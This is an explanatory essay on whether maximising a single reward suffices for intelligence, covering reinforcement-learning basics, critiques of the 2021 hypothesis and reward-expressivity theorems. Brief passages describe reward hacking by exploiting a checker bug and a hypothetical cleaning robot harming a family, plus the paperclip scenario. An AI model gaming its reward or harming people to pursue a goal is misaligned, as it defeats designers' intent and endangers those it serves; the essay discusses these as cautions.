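# Whether Maximising a Simple Reward Is Enough to Produce Complex Behaviour

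## The claim and the terms needed to judge it

The reward-is-enough hypothesis is the claim that an agent which maximised a single number, its reward, in a rich enough world would have to show all the abilities people associate with intelligence, from perception and language to social skill. It comes from *Reward is enough* (Silver, Singh and colleagues, 2021), a paper by four researchers in reinforcement learning, the branch of artificial intelligence that studies learning from rewards. They contrast it with the older practice of giving each ability a separate problem, such as parsing for language or object recognition for perception.

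The claim is broad and disputed. Glukhov (2022), in *Reward is not enough*, denies that reward maximisation explains perception, language, social intelligence or most of the other abilities on the list. He traces the idea to *Homo economicus*, the self-interested actor of economic theory, and finds that it overlaps heavily with radical behaviourism in psychology. The dispute is partly about what "enough" means. Someone can grant that a perfect reward maximiser would be intelligent and still doubt that any training process would produce one.

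### Agents, rewards and a game with three forks

Reinforcement learning divides the world into an agent, which makes decisions, and an environment, which is everything else. Silver and colleagues define the agent narrowly as only the part that decides, so a robot's body, including its sensors and motors, belongs to the environment. At each step, the agent receives an observation and chooses an action. The environment changes in response and returns a new observation and a reward, a single number that measures how well the agent is doing at that moment. The reward can be zero nearly all the time. AlphaZero, the DeepMind program that learned Go, chess and shogi by playing against itself, received 0 at every move until the last, and then +1 for a win or −1 for a loss.

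A reward indicates how good an action was, but not what a better one would have been. In *Reinforcement Learning*, Barto (2019) compares it to the judgement of a film critic, who can pan a film without knowing how to improve it. The principle of learning from rewards is much older than the field. Barto finds it in the "law of effect" of the psychologist Edward Thorndike, who wrote in 1911 that animals become more likely to repeat a response followed by satisfaction and less likely to repeat one followed by discomfort. In 1948 Alan Turing sketched a machine that used a similar principle, in which a "pleasure" signal made tentative settings permanent and a "pain" signal cancelled them.

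A small game makes the other terms easier to follow. A player walks through a building and goes left or right at each of three forks. Going left at the first fork leads to a wing where every corridor ends in a prize, and going right leads to a wing with no prizes. The reward is 0 for the first two moves. After the third, it is 1 if the player finds a prize and 0 otherwise. Only the first choice affects the result, a feature borrowed from an even smaller example in Pignatelli, Ferret and colleagues (2023), *A Survey of Temporal Credit Assignment in Deep Reinforcement Learning*.

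One walk through the building is an episode. The return is the total of the rewards from some moment to the end of the episode, often with later rewards counted for less:

$$G_t = r_t + \gamma\, r_{t+1} + \gamma^2 r_{t+2} + \dots$$

Here $r_t$ is the reward at step $t$, and $\gamma$, the discount factor, is a number between 0 and 1. If $\gamma$ is 0.9, the return of a winning walk is 0.81 from the first fork, 0.9 from the second and 1 from the third. If $\gamma$ is 1, rewards are not discounted, so the return is 1 from every fork. The rest of the example uses $\gamma = 1$.

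A policy is the rule the agent uses to choose its next action, usually by giving each option a probability. *Reinforcement Learning* (Murphy, 2025) describes the aim of reinforcement learning as finding a policy that maximises the expected sum of rewards, which is the sum averaged over all the chance involved.

Suppose the player tosses a coin at each fork. Half of all walks then end in a prize, so the value at the entrance, meaning the return to expect from there onward, is ½. One step later, the value is 1 if the player went left and 0 if the player went right, even though the player has received no reward yet. The advantage of an action is how much better it is than the average from that point. Going left at the first fork has an advantage of +½ and going right has −½, while every choice at the second and third forks has an advantage of 0.

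### How a reward changes a policy

In most current systems the policy is a neural network, and its behaviour depends on a very large set of adjustable numbers, the parameters. A policy gradient method changes them as follows. The agent plays an episode with its present policy. For each action it took, the method works out which small change to the parameters would have made that action more probable. It then makes that change in proportion to how well things turned out, so that a good result gives a strong push towards the action and a bad one gives a weak push or a push away. After many episodes the policy leans towards whatever has tended to earn reward. In symbols:

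$$\nabla_\theta J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_t A_t\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)\right]$$

The left side is the direction to move the parameters $\theta$ to raise $J$, the expected return. On the right, $\pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)$ is the probability that the policy takes action $a_t$ in situation $s_t$, and the gradient of its logarithm is the direction that raises that probability. $A_t$ is the weight given to that direction at each step. It can be the advantage or, in the simplest version of the method, the return. $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over episodes played with the current policy.

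The choice of weight matters a good deal. Suppose the player has one parameter per fork, which a logistic curve turns into a probability, and every fork starts at fifty-fifty. The player goes left, right, right and finds a prize. If the weight is the plain return of 1, an update with a step size of 1 raises the chance of all three choices from 50% to about 62%, even though only the first affected whether the player won. Over many games, the updates at the other two forks cancel out because winning walks go both ways there, while the updates at the first fork add up because only "left" ever wins.

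With the true advantages as weights there would be no need to wait, because the idle choices would get a weight of 0 from the start. But nobody hands the learner the true advantages. It has to estimate them from the same wins and losses, and methods differ mainly in how they do it. (GRPO, a method common in training language models, compares several complete answers to the same question.)

### Credit assignment

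The credit assignment problem is the problem of working out which earlier actions were responsible for a later reward. The name goes back to a 1961 paper by Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of artificial intelligence. In chess it is clear who won, but as Minsky wrote, in a line Pignatelli and colleagues quote, "each ultimate success is associated with a vast number of internal decisions". A learning program has to work out how to divide the credit among those decisions.

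Minsky imagined a task with a million decisions and asked whether each could receive a millionth of the credit. He thought this would work only where the decisions hardly depend on one another, and that machines built that way would be weak at solving problems. As an example, he cited a program by a researcher named Friedberg, which generated short computer programs of 64 instructions and, whenever one worked, reinforced each of its instructions separately. It learned a few extremely simple tasks, but took about a thousand times as long as pure chance would have. Minsky thought this was because the credit belonged to groups of instructions working together. For hard problems, he wanted success defined more locally, with reinforcement for reaching subgoals.

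*Temporal Credit Assignment in Reinforcement Learning* (Sutton, 1984) is named after the part of the problem that concerns time. It was the doctoral thesis of Richard Sutton, who later co-wrote the 2021 hypothesis. Barto, who supervised it, describes the approach that Sutton developed there and in later work, known as temporal-difference learning. The learner keeps a running prediction of future reward and corrects each prediction using the next one, so it need not wait for the end of the episode. In the building with three forks, a player who has found a few prizes in the left wing comes to expect one on entering it. The first fork then has its own signal, because the player's expectations rise after a left turn and fall after a right turn. Arthur Samuel's checkers program of the 1950s had already used a similar method, moving the score of a board position towards the score of the positions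 likely to follow.

There is also a structural credit assignment problem, which involves determining which parameters inside a neural network deserve credit, but "credit assignment" alone normally refers to the temporal problem. Pignatelli and colleagues describe the temporal problem as learning the influence of an action on an outcome from a finite amount of experience. Much of the difficulty comes from that limit on experience, because when rewards are late and noisy, a lucky result can look just like a skilful one until the learner has seen many of both. Pignatelli and colleagues add that the field still has no settled mathematical definition of credit.

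### Writing as a sequence of actions

A language model is a neural network that takes a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every token that might come next. A token is a small unit of text, such as a short word, part of a longer word, or a punctuation mark. In pre-training, developers run the network over a very large body of text and adjust its parameters to make the actual next token more probable. Pre-training uses no reward. The text already contains the correct next token at every position, which is why Murphy classes language-model training as self-supervised learning and treats reinforcement learning as something more complicated. A model with only this training is called a base model.

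A language model produces an answer by picking a token according to its probabilities, adding it to the text, and computing new probabilities for the next one. This is a reinforcement learning loop. The observation is the question plus everything written so far, the action is the next token, and the policy is the model. The episode ends when the model produces an end-of-answer marker. The reward might be 1 if a program checks the final answer and it is correct, and 0 if it is not. The policy gradient then applies unchanged, making tokens from answers that scored well more probable in the contexts where they appeared.

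Silver and colleagues also describe uttering sentences as a complex sequence of actions, chosen in response to the sentences the speaker hears. They have in mind a speaker who influences others in a shared world, by negotiating for food or calling out a warning, which is quite different from a model answering exam questions.

The scale also differs. The building has eight possible routes, while a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows 125 trillion possible answers of just three tokens. An answer with written-out reasoning can be thousands of tokens long, with one reward at the end for all of them. A network with random parameters would practically never produce a correct answer. A base model's initial policy already puts most of its probability on readable text, and often on sensible attempts. So when a language model improves under rewards, it takes a further experiment to find out how much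 of the ability came from the rewards and how much the base model already had.

### Two hypotheses and three questions

The literature contains two claims with similar names. The older is the reward hypothesis, which Abel, Precup and colleagues (2021), in *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, credit to Sutton and the computer scientist Michael Littman. It holds that "all of what we mean by goals and purposes" can be thought of as the "maximization of the expected value of the cumulative sum" of a single number received over time. This is a claim about which goals a designer can state. It has its own critics and literature. Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2023), in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, set out to specify exactly what a goal must be like for the hypothesis to hold, and Abel, Ho and Harutyunyan (2024), in *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning*, list it as one of the three dogmas.

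Silver and colleagues' reward-is-enough hypothesis is that intelligence and the abilities that go with it "can be understood as subserving the maximisation of reward" by an agent in its environment; to subserve is to serve as a means. They warn in a footnote against confusing this with the reward hypothesis, the conjecture that rewards can represent all goals. Their own hypothesis is about the abilities that arise implicitly from pursuing any one of those goals.

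Neither claim implies the other. Even if a designer could write every goal as a reward, an agent pursuing a simple reward, such as one for keeping its battery charged, might not acquire language. An agent might also acquire language by pursuing a goal that can be written as a single number, even if some other goals cannot.

The word "implicitly" matters because a designer who wants grammatical sentences could reward each one. Silver and colleagues accept that, in principle, a suitably chosen reward can induce any behaviour. They make the much stronger claim that an agent develops the abilities by maximising one of many ordinary rewards that nobody designed to produce them.

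"Reward Is Enough" separates its hypothesis from a conjecture about learning. The hypothesis concerns an agent that is good at maximising reward, by whatever method, including algorithms nobody has discovered yet. The conjecture is that powerful agents learning by trial and error in complex environments will in practice become good at maximising reward and develop sophisticated intelligence. The paper gives no guarantee about how much experience this would take, and it notes that one can construct environments in which learning fails.

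This raises three questions, and a result that answers one may not answer the others. Suppose a mathematician has a program that can check whether a proof is valid, and wants a system that writes illuminating proofs.

Expression concerns whether a reward can capture the goal. The checker can give a reward of 1 for a valid proof and 0 for anything else, but it is a separate question whether any single number could capture how illuminating a proof is. That question is about how goals relate to numbers, and one can study it without training a system. Reward hacking, in which a system scores well without doing what its designers wanted, often starts with a reward that doesn't match the goal. If the system gets its reward by exploiting a bug in the checker, the training has worked, but the reward did not capture what the mathematician wanted.

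The question about optimal behaviour is whether a system that earned the highest possible reward would show the ability. Suppose a mathematician gives a system a reward of 1 for each valid proof. Whether a system that scored 1 every time would understand mathematics depends on what the environment demands. If all the theorems are close variants of one another, the system could earn full marks by memorising a template. The reward-is-enough hypothesis is that a system that maximised its reward would show the ability in environments as varied as the natural world.

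Learnability is whether training can find that behaviour, given the system's current policy and the experience it can get. Barto calls reinforcement learning "selectional" because, like natural selection, it has to generate alternatives before it can choose among them. A system that has never produced a valid proof scores 0 on every attempt. No attempt is then better than the average, so every estimated advantage is 0 and the policy gradient leaves the parameters unchanged.

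## The argument from rich environments and the objections to it

The argument that Silver and colleagues give for their claim about optimal behaviour has five steps:

1. An agent has a goal, and the total of a single number over time measures how well it achieves that goal.
2. In a world as complex as the natural one, an agent needs many different abilities to get a high total.
3. So any agent that maximises its reward in such a world has those abilities.
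4. Many different rewards in the same world call for much the same abilities.
5. So the choice of reward matters little to whether intelligence appears.

"Reward Is Enough" gives the example of a squirrel whose reward is a full stomach. To avoid hunger, it has to recognise good nuts, pick them up in wind, rain or snow, choose where to bury them and remember the places. It also has to bluff about where its stores are so that other animals don't steal them. The squirrel isn't rewarded directly for remembering or bluffing, but it goes hungry if it fails at either. If its reward were survival time, freedom from pain or number of offspring, it would need nearly the same abilities.

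Another example is a reward of +1 for every round pebble an agent collects. An agent has to recognise pebbles and find its way to a beach to collect even a modest number. One that maximised the count might also study the tides, persuade people to help, use vehicles, quarry rock and shape its own pebbles, and eventually set up a company.

Silver and colleagues think this view of abilities also explains why they exist. A researcher who treats perception as its own problem asks whether a system can tell crocodiles from logs. A researcher who starts from reward would ask what harm a mistake would do, which depends on whether the animal is walking or swimming. The abilities would also develop as parts of one system, whereas researchers who build them separately still have to work out how to combine them.

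The argument depends heavily on what "maximise" means. Silver and colleagues define an agent as having limited memory and computing time. The best that a squirrel-sized brain can do may not involve language. An agent with fewer limits might eventually build a machine to harvest nuts in order to keep its hunger down. The pebble example needs an agent with fewer limits too, because a robot could collect a fair number of pebbles by walking along a beach all day, without persuading anyone to help. It would need a company only if it were to get near the highest possible score. So the argument covers agents that come close to the best their world allows, and an agent that merely does well may have few of the abilities.

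The last step also has an exception. If the reward is 1 at every moment regardless of what the agent does, every behaviour maximises it, including doing nothing. Silver and colleagues claim only that intelligence "may be quite robust" to the choice of reward.

### The conjecture about learning

Silver and colleagues separately conjecture that agents learning by trial and error will develop complex behaviour in practice. They reason that if an agent can keep adjusting its behaviour to increase its reward, it must eventually produce any ability that its world repeatedly requires.

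The condition is hard to meet. Suppose a robot gathers 1,000 pebbles a day by walking along a beach, while a quarry would take a year to build and then produce a million a day. Every hour the robot spends building the quarry lowers its reward for that year. A learning method that tries small changes and keeps those that help will therefore keep it gathering pebbles on the beach. A robot that could predict the quarry's output might build one, but it would need an accurate model of something it had never done.

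Silver and colleagues consider whether a reward, being a single number, carries too little information for an agent to learn from. They answer that the agent can also learn by predicting its future reward, modelling how one observation leads to another and watching other agents. On this view, the reward defines the goal, but the agent gets much of its knowledge from other signals.

### Why they reject the alternatives

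Silver and colleagues also consider what else might be enough for intelligence. Prediction helps an agent understand its experience but does not determine how it should act. An animal that could perfectly forecast where nuts will fall would still need a reason to go there. The neuroscientific theory that brains work to minimise surprise has the same problem, because an agent that only minimises surprise cannot take on an arbitrary goal such as checkmating an opponent.

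"Reward Is Enough" argues that imitation is limited to what people already do and cannot serve non-human goals in non-human surroundings. Stored data has a similar limit. Many recordings of squirrels gathering nuts are unlikely to show how to build a nut harvester. An agent that acts for itself, by contrast, can test and correct its knowledge where it is failing. The paper treats evolution as one case of reward maximisation, with reproductive success as the reward and mutation as part of the search, but engineers can choose other goals and faster methods.

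The point about prediction follows almost from logic alone, since a forecast contains no preference, but the point about imitation is a guess about how much a system can do by recombining what millions of people have written. Neither is an objection to training a system first to imitate and then to maximise reward, as developers do with many language models.

### Whether the claim could turn out false

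Roitblat, in TechTalks' *Building artificial intelligence* (2021), calls the hypothesis so vague that it is almost meaningless. He also finds it circular, because Silver and colleagues define intelligence as the ability to achieve goals, measure success by reward, and then explain intelligence as the result of maximising reward. He compares this to a character in Molière who explains that opium causes sleep because it has a sleep-inducing virtue.

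The hypothesis would be true by definition if it were meant to explain only "intelligence", but it also covers memory, perception and language, which can be defined without mentioning reward. A squirrel in a forest with ripe nuts on every branch all year could stay well fed without a memory. So the claim can be false once someone names a particular world, reward and ability. The general version is harder to refute because Silver and colleagues give no measure of how rich a world is, apart from the abilities it demands. If an agent scored highly without language, a defender could always answer that its world was too simple. In slides for a 2025 course, a lecturer at McGill University presents the paper more modestly, as "a thought experiment" about whether reward could serve as one overarching way to pose the problem of intelligence. People judge that kind of proposal by how useful it is.

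Roitblat borrows a second criticism from the biologists Stephen Jay Gould and Richard Lewontin. Anyone who builds a dome on arches gets roughly triangular spaces between the arches. Those in St Mark's in Venice are richly decorated, but the spaces were a result of the structure and the decoration came afterwards. An ability may likewise be a by-product of something else. This weakens any attempt to infer from an ability the reward that must have produced it, as Silver and colleagues do when they explain why animals recognise crocodiles, but it does not affect their claim that a maximiser in a demanding world would need the ability.

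### The ant on the beach

Herbert Simon, a founder of artificial intelligence, gave an older version of the idea that complex behaviour can have a simple source. In *The Sciences of the Artificial* (1969) he described an ant walking home across a beach. Its path is irregular, but the complexity comes mostly from the beach, because the ant is only going round the obstacles it meets. Simon thought much the same might be true of people.

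Glukhov makes a related point about economics, where researchers have obtained believable behaviour from simulated financial markets with "zero-intelligence" traders. He concludes that the rules of the market, rather than the traders, produce the complexity. If so, an observer could easily credit a reward-maximising agent with abilities it does not have.

Silver and colleagues would agree that the environment accounts for much of the complexity in behaviour, since that is the second step of their argument. But Simon's example of an ant on a beach shows that a complicated path is poor evidence of a complicated mind. The ant's path winds because it goes round obstacles, and on a flat beach the same ant would walk straight home. A better test of whether behaviour depends on an ability is to remove the ability and see whether the reward falls. A squirrel goes hungry if it loses its memory, but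 an ant can still get home without a map of the beach.

If, as the example of the ant suggests, the richness of the world matters more than the choice of reward, the hard part of the engineering is supplying a rich enough world. Engineers must either build one or let the agent learn in the real world, where experience is slow to gather and mistakes can do damage.

### What there is to select from

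Roitblat also objects that rewards select among behaviours but do not create them. A mouse in a cave will not learn to fly and use sonar, whatever the reward. Pigeons seemed easy to train with food because researchers happened to train them to peck a lighted key, which pigeons tend to do in a dark box even without food. He notes that even AlphaZero got the rules of its games and a method for searching through moves from its designers.

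Glukhov has an example that makes the objection more exact. A sender wants to get a message across a noisy channel and can repeat it $N$ times. Glukhov writes the sender's score, up to a constant factor, as

$$R(N) = -\alpha f^N - \beta N$$

where $f$ is roughly the chance of an error in one transmission, $\alpha$ is the cost of getting the message wrong and $\beta$ is the cost of each repetition. If $f$ is 0.1, $\alpha$ is 1,000 and $\beta$ is 1, the scores for one to four transmissions are −101, −12, −4 and −4.1, so the best choice is three. Trial and error will find that easily. It will not find a block code, which adds a short summary of the data that the receiver can use to repair errors. The code that Richard Hamming published in 1950 protects four binary digits with three extra ones. Sending each digit three times takes twelve digits, and Hamming's code takes seven. Glukhov calls repetition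 an optimisation and block codes an invention, and he holds that no agent trained on a single reward could make the invention.

His conclusion goes further than the example supports. An agent that can only choose $N$ will never produce a block code because the code is not among its options. An agent that writes computer programs could produce one, but would have to find it among a vast number of useless programs. Whether it would succeed depends on where its search starts and how much guidance it gets. The objection is therefore serious for the conjecture about learning, but it does not affect the claim about optimal behaviour, because an agent that maximised its score would use the better code.

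### Knowledge from before birth

Silver and colleagues accept that some knowledge has to be innate, supplied by evolution in animals and by designers in machines. They give the example of a newborn gazelle, which may have to run from a lion before it could learn what lions are. They add that the learned share of knowledge grows in richer worlds and longer lives, because no brain could hold everything it might need. A human baby, for example, may be born in the Arctic or in Africa, and would need to know about polar bears and ice in one case and lions and savannah in the other.

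This concession does little to weaken the claim about optimal behaviour, because a gazelle that maximises its survival must know to run, wherever the knowledge came from. It weakens the conjecture more. If a young animal inherits much of what it needs to know, its quick learning is weak evidence that a machine could start with nothing and learn as much. A reader commenting on Roitblat's article in TechTalks replied that nobody assumes a blank brain, since survival and reproduction shaped the inherited mechanisms too. But then the learner is a whole line of ancestors over millions of years rather than one animal in one lifetime, and "enough" means that rewards of some kind acted somewhere in that history.

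### Behaviourism and economic man

Behaviourists such as B. F. Skinner explained what animals and people do by their history of rewards and punishments. Glukhov compares this theory with that of Silver and colleagues, matching stimuli to states, responses to actions, and reinforcement to reward. Silver and colleagues had tried to prevent this comparison by writing that their agents, unlike those of behaviourism, can build and use an internal state. Glukhov replies that even Skinner did not deny inner states, but thought they were products of the organism's history and added little to the explanation of behaviour.

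Roitblat recalls why behaviourism lost ground as a theory of language. In a 1959 review, the linguist Noam Chomsky imagined someone who looks at a painting and says "Dutch". Skinner would have to say that some feature of the painting prompted the word because of past rewards. But the viewer might as easily have said "hideous" or suggested lunch, and Skinner could have given the same explanation for either remark after hearing it.

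In an engineered system, the internal state is a real difference. If an agent predicts the results of its actions, a researcher can remove the predictor and measure what happens. An agent with a predictor can also respond sensibly to a situation in which it has never received a reward, by working out what would follow from each choice. But the 2021 hypothesis does not specify what is inside the agent, and on that point Glukhov is right that the two theories overlap heavily.

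Glukhov also tests the idea against economics. The typical innovator can expect little or no gain, because the rest of society captures most of the benefit, and many criminals would earn more over a lifetime in lawful work. The obvious reply is that money is not the only reward, and that status or a sense of calling may also count. Glukhov expects this reply and says that once such things count, nobody can tell what a person is maximising. This is a fair objection to explaining human lives by reward, but it has less force against machines, because engineers write the reward and know what it is.

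Silver and colleagues imagined a kitchen robot whose reward is cleanliness. They expected it to learn to follow conversation so that it could predict messes, and to encourage young children to make fewer of them. Glukhov objects that it could also get rid of the pets, the children and their parents to keep the kitchen clean for good. A person would have to impose constraints, because a robot cannot safely learn by trial and error that it must not kill.

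A robot that could do this would be highly capable, so the example does not refute the claim that maximising reward produces intelligence. It does show that the choice of reward can greatly affect what an intelligent system does, even when it has little effect on whether the system becomes intelligent.

### Rewards measured in the world

Four years later, two of the four researchers, Silver and Sutton (2025), directly addressed the choice of reward in *Welcome to the Era of Experience*. They repeated the 2021 hypothesis in cautious terms, as an argument that a single reward "may be sufficient" for broad intelligence if an agent optimises it very effectively. They admitted that an agent chasing one fixed signal does not look like a general-purpose assistant that people can steer.

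Silver and Sutton propose using grounded rewards, which measure what happened after the agent acted. A person's rating of a cake recipe is grounded if someone has baked the cake, eaten it and reported how it tasted, but not if an expert has only read the recipe and scored it. They argue that judging actions in advance limits how well an agent can perform, because the agent cannot discover a strategy that the judge fails to appreciate. They suggest signals such as resting heart rate for a health assistant, exam results for a language tutor and carbon dioxide levels for an agent working on the climate.

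To let people steer the agent, they would have a neural network turn such signals into one number that suits the user's goal. For "improve my fitness", it might combine heart rate, sleep and steps taken. If the user were dissatisfied, the network would change the combination. One way to write this is

$$\max_{\phi}\; U(\pi_\phi), \qquad \pi_\phi = \arg\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_\pi\left[\sum_t r_\phi(t)\right]$$

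On the right, the agent finds the policy $\pi_\phi$ that maximises the current reward $r_\phi$, which the network computes from the measurements. On the left, the system adjusts the network's parameters $\phi$ so that the resulting behaviour raises the user's satisfaction, $U$. A small amount of human feedback could then direct a lot of learning.

Silver and Sutton's proposal partly answers Glukhov's complaint about the robot. They suggest that in the familiar story of an AI that turns all the Earth's resources into paperclips, signs of human concern could change the AI's reward long before that point. They concede that there is "no guarantee of perfect alignment". The proposal also relies on people noticing and undoing mistakes, and they could not undo the loss of a family.

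Their main evidence that the change has begun is AlphaProof, a DeepMind program that proves theorems in a formal language. It started with around 100,000 proofs by human mathematicians, then generated about 100 million more by working with a system that checks them. This is impressive evidence that a program can learn from experience, but it doesn't show that a program can do so without human examples, since AlphaProof started with them.

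### Sutton's case against language models

Sutton has since become more critical of imitation, as he explained in a September 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (Patel, *Richard Sutton*, 2025). He holds that intelligence is the ability to achieve goals, and that predicting the next token is not a goal because the prediction does not change what comes next. Without a goal, he argues, no response is better than another, so a language model has no standard for testing what it supposedly knows. He adds that the model does not learn from events, since a surprising answer from a user causes no lasting adjustment.

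Patel answered that imitation gives a model a sensible starting point, because the model then gets some answers right and rewards can reinforce them. He also said that the language model that had reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad seemed to have the goal of solving problems. Sutton agreed that a system can have the goal of finding a proof, but he thought mathematics was closer to planning, and that an agent has to learn about the physical world by acting in it. That concession narrows his objection to models trained only by imitation and models that stop learning once people start using them.

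The two also disagreed about what makes humans special. Patel cited the anthropologist Joseph Henrich on seal hunting in the Arctic, which involves so many steps that no one could reason them all out, so the young have to copy their elders. Sutton accepted the account but called imitation a small addition to trial and error. He said that understanding a squirrel would get us almost all the way to understanding human intelligence. Human text is an excellent starting point for an AI system if what people learn by copying others matters most, but if Sutton is right, such a system starts from only the small addition.

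In a follow-up episode of the Dwarkesh Podcast, Patel called imitation "short horizon RL" with an episode one token long. The mathematics partly bears this out. Suppose a model picks a token $a$ at random according to its own probabilities and gets a reward $r$ of 1 if it matches the actual next token, $y$, and 0 otherwise. The average policy gradient is then

$$\mathbb{E}\left[r\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a)\right] = \pi_\theta(y)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y)$$

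Ordinary pre-training uses the same expression without the factor $\pi_\theta(y)$. At any given position, both methods push the parameters in the same direction, but the version with rewards pushes weakly when the model gave the correct token a low probability. Sutton's objection still applies, because the text continues in the same way whichever token the model picks, so the model is never exposed to the consequences of its choice.

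Sutton also described to Patel an agent with four parts: a policy, a value function, a sense of its current situation and a model of what its actions will lead to. The agent learns the model from everything it senses, and reward is only a small, though crucial, part of that model. So even Sutton, who co-wrote "Reward is enough", does not think an agent should learn from reward alone.

Sutton has become more sharply critical of the field. In the abstract of *The Oak Architecture*, a 2025 talk at the NeurIPS machine-learning conference, he wrote that AI had to an extent "lost its way". In June 2026, according to The Decoder's *Turing Award winner Rich Sutton founds Oak Lab to build AI agents*, he argued that generative AI cannot make real discoveries because it cannot evaluate its own outputs. That is a reasonable worry about a model on its own, but a proof checker or a laboratory test can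 do the evaluating instead, and this is how AlphaProof went beyond its human examples.

### Two companies built on these views

Silver and Sutton have each started a company. Silver left Google DeepMind in January 2026 to lead Ineffable Intelligence, in London. Fortune's *Google DeepMind AI researcher David Silver leaves to found AI startup* (2026) says he is known as one of reinforcement learning's most dogmatic proponents, who argued that it was the only way to an AI that surpasses human knowledge. Kahn's *Ineffable Intelligence adds 6 "cofounders," hiring from Google DeepMind and InstaDeep* (2026) reports that the company raised $1.1 billion in April at a valuation of $5 billion. Its backers include Sovereign AI (2026), a British government fund.

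The plan is close to a direct test of the 2021 conjecture. In *Partnering with Ineffable Intelligence*, Huang and Lin write on behalf of another investor that the system will have "No pre-training. No imitation." They hope it will rediscover language, science and mathematics for itself in a world built to teach it. The size of the investment shows how much some investors expect, but it isn't evidence that the conjecture is true.

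Sutton founded Oak Lab in July 2026 with his former student Khurram Javed. When he announced the company, he called current deep-learning methods "weak and inefficient" (Constantin, 2026, *Richard Sutton leaves Carmack to start his own AI lab*). The company aims to build an agent that never stops learning and runs on about 20 watts, roughly the power a human brain uses. In the podcast *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed* (Sequoia Capital, 2026), Sutton estimates that language models amount to about a quarter of intelligence, and the two founders call training on synthetic data "a big mistake".

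The companies differ over where an agent's experience should come from. Ineffable plans to build simulated worlds for its agent. Sutton and Javed believe the real world is far more complex than any agent or simulator, so an agent's knowledge is always approximate and needs constant updating. They call this the big world hypothesis. If they are right, an agent trained in a simulator would still have a great deal to learn in the real world.

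Ineffable has not yet published anything that would help settle the matter. FutureSearch, a forecasting company, found no paper, demonstration or benchmark result from Ineffable after Ineffable's hires in September 2026. FutureSearch's median estimate for Ineffable's first public technical work was November 2027.

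## Theorems on which goals a single reward can express

Sutton's reward hypothesis, that every goal can be described as maximising the expected total of a single numerical reward, began as an informal conjecture. To test it mathematically, researchers have to define a goal without mentioning reward. Bowling and colleagues define one as a set of preferences over histories, where a history is everything an agent observes and does, in order. Since actions have uncertain results, the preferences must also cover lotteries, such as a 30% chance of one history and a 70% chance of another.

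In the 1940s, the mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern worked out four conditions, or axioms, that determine when a number can represent preferences over lotteries.

- Completeness: given any two lotteries, the traveller prefers one of them or finds them equally good.
- Transitivity: since the beach beats the city and the city beats the campsite, the beach must also beat the campsite.
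- Independence: the traveller must prefer a coin toss between the beach and the campsite to a coin toss between the city and the campsite, because the two tosses differ only in what heads brings. The same goes for any other odds.
- Continuity: at some odds, a gamble between the beach and the campsite must be exactly as good as the city.

If someone's preferences satisfy all four conditions, they rank lotteries as if they had given each outcome a number, called its utility, and compared the lotteries' average utilities. Say the traveller finds the city exactly as good as a 70% chance of the beach and a 30% chance of the campsite. If the beach has a utility of 1 and the campsite 0, the city has a utility of 0.7. The choice of 1 and 0 is arbitrary, like the zero and the unit of a temperature scale.

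### What a sum of rewards requires

A utility belongs to a whole history, while rewards arrive one step at a time. Bowling and colleagues point out that it is easy to get from one to the other, by letting the reward for each step be the change in utility that it brings:

$$r(t; h) = u(h \cdot t) - u(h)$$

Here $h$ is the history so far, $t$ is the new step (one observation and one action), and $h \cdot t$ is the history with $t$ added. These rewards add up to the utility of the whole history. So the four axioms alone guarantee that some reward exists, but it may depend on everything that has happened so far.

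Most reinforcement-learning algorithms assume a Markov reward, which depends only on the latest step. In most problems, that means the current state and action. To guarantee a Markov reward, Bowling and colleagues add a fifth axiom, temporal γ-indifference. Under this axiom, putting the same step in front of two possible futures multiplies the difference in value between them by a factor $\gamma(t)$, between 0 and 1, whatever the futures are. For example, if the step is a day's wait at the airport and the factor is 0.9, the beach's advantage over the city falls from 0.3 to 0.27.

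Preferences alone contain no such differences, so the axiom has to express them through lotteries. For any step $t$ and any futures $A$ and $B$, the agent must be indifferent between these two:

$$\tfrac{1}{1+\gamma(t)}(t \cdot A) + \tfrac{\gamma(t)}{1+\gamma(t)}B \;\sim\; \tfrac{1}{1+\gamma(t)}(t \cdot B) + \tfrac{\gamma(t)}{1+\gamma(t)}A$$

When $\gamma(t)$ is 1, the traveller is equally likely to get the beach or the city, and one of the two comes after a day's wait. The axiom holds if the traveller doesn't care which one is delayed.

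Replacing each lottery with its average utility and rearranging gives

$$u(t \cdot A) - \gamma(t)\,u(A) = u(t \cdot B) - \gamma(t)\,u(B)$$

The left side contains only $A$ and the right side only $B$, so this quantity must be the same for every future. Calling it $r(t)$ gives

$$u(t \cdot h) = r(t) + \gamma(t)\,u(h)$$

This is the ordinary return, a reward now plus a discounted sum of later ones, except that the discount can vary from step to step. Bowling and colleagues prove that preferences satisfy the five axioms if and only if some Markov reward, with a discount of this kind, represents them. They also checked the proof in Lean, a program that verifies mathematics. To apply the theorem to policies, they assume that a person prefers one policy to another if, from some time on, that person always prefers the histories the first policy leads to.

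The reward hypothesis is therefore true of some goals and false of others, and the axioms mark the boundary.

### Goals that break an axiom

A goal that limits an average can violate independence. Suppose a delivery firm wants to deliver as many parcels as possible while keeping its expected emissions to 10 units a day. A small van delivers 10 parcels a day and emits 10 units. A large van delivers 20 and emits 20, which is over the limit, so the firm prefers the small van. Now suppose a coin toss each morning decides whether the roads are open. The large van then averages 10 parcels and 10 units, which is within the limit, while the small van averages 5 of each. The firm now prefers the large van, although the only change was to mix the same idle day into both options. Bowling and colleagues use a similar case to show that the hypothesis can fail for constrained problems, a standard type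 in reinforcement learning.

Many people's choices break independence too. In a puzzle from the economist Maurice Allais, people often prefer a guaranteed $1 million to a gamble with a 10% chance of $5 million, an 89% chance of $1 million and a 1% chance of nothing. Yet they also prefer a 10% chance of $5 million to an 11% chance of $1 million. Within each choice, both options share an 89% chance of the same outcome, and the two choices differ only in that outcome, which is $1 million in the first and nothing in the second. Bowling and colleagues reply that how people behave is separate from how they would state their goals. That reply is fair if people regard their choices as mistakes, but some may stand by them because they value certainty.

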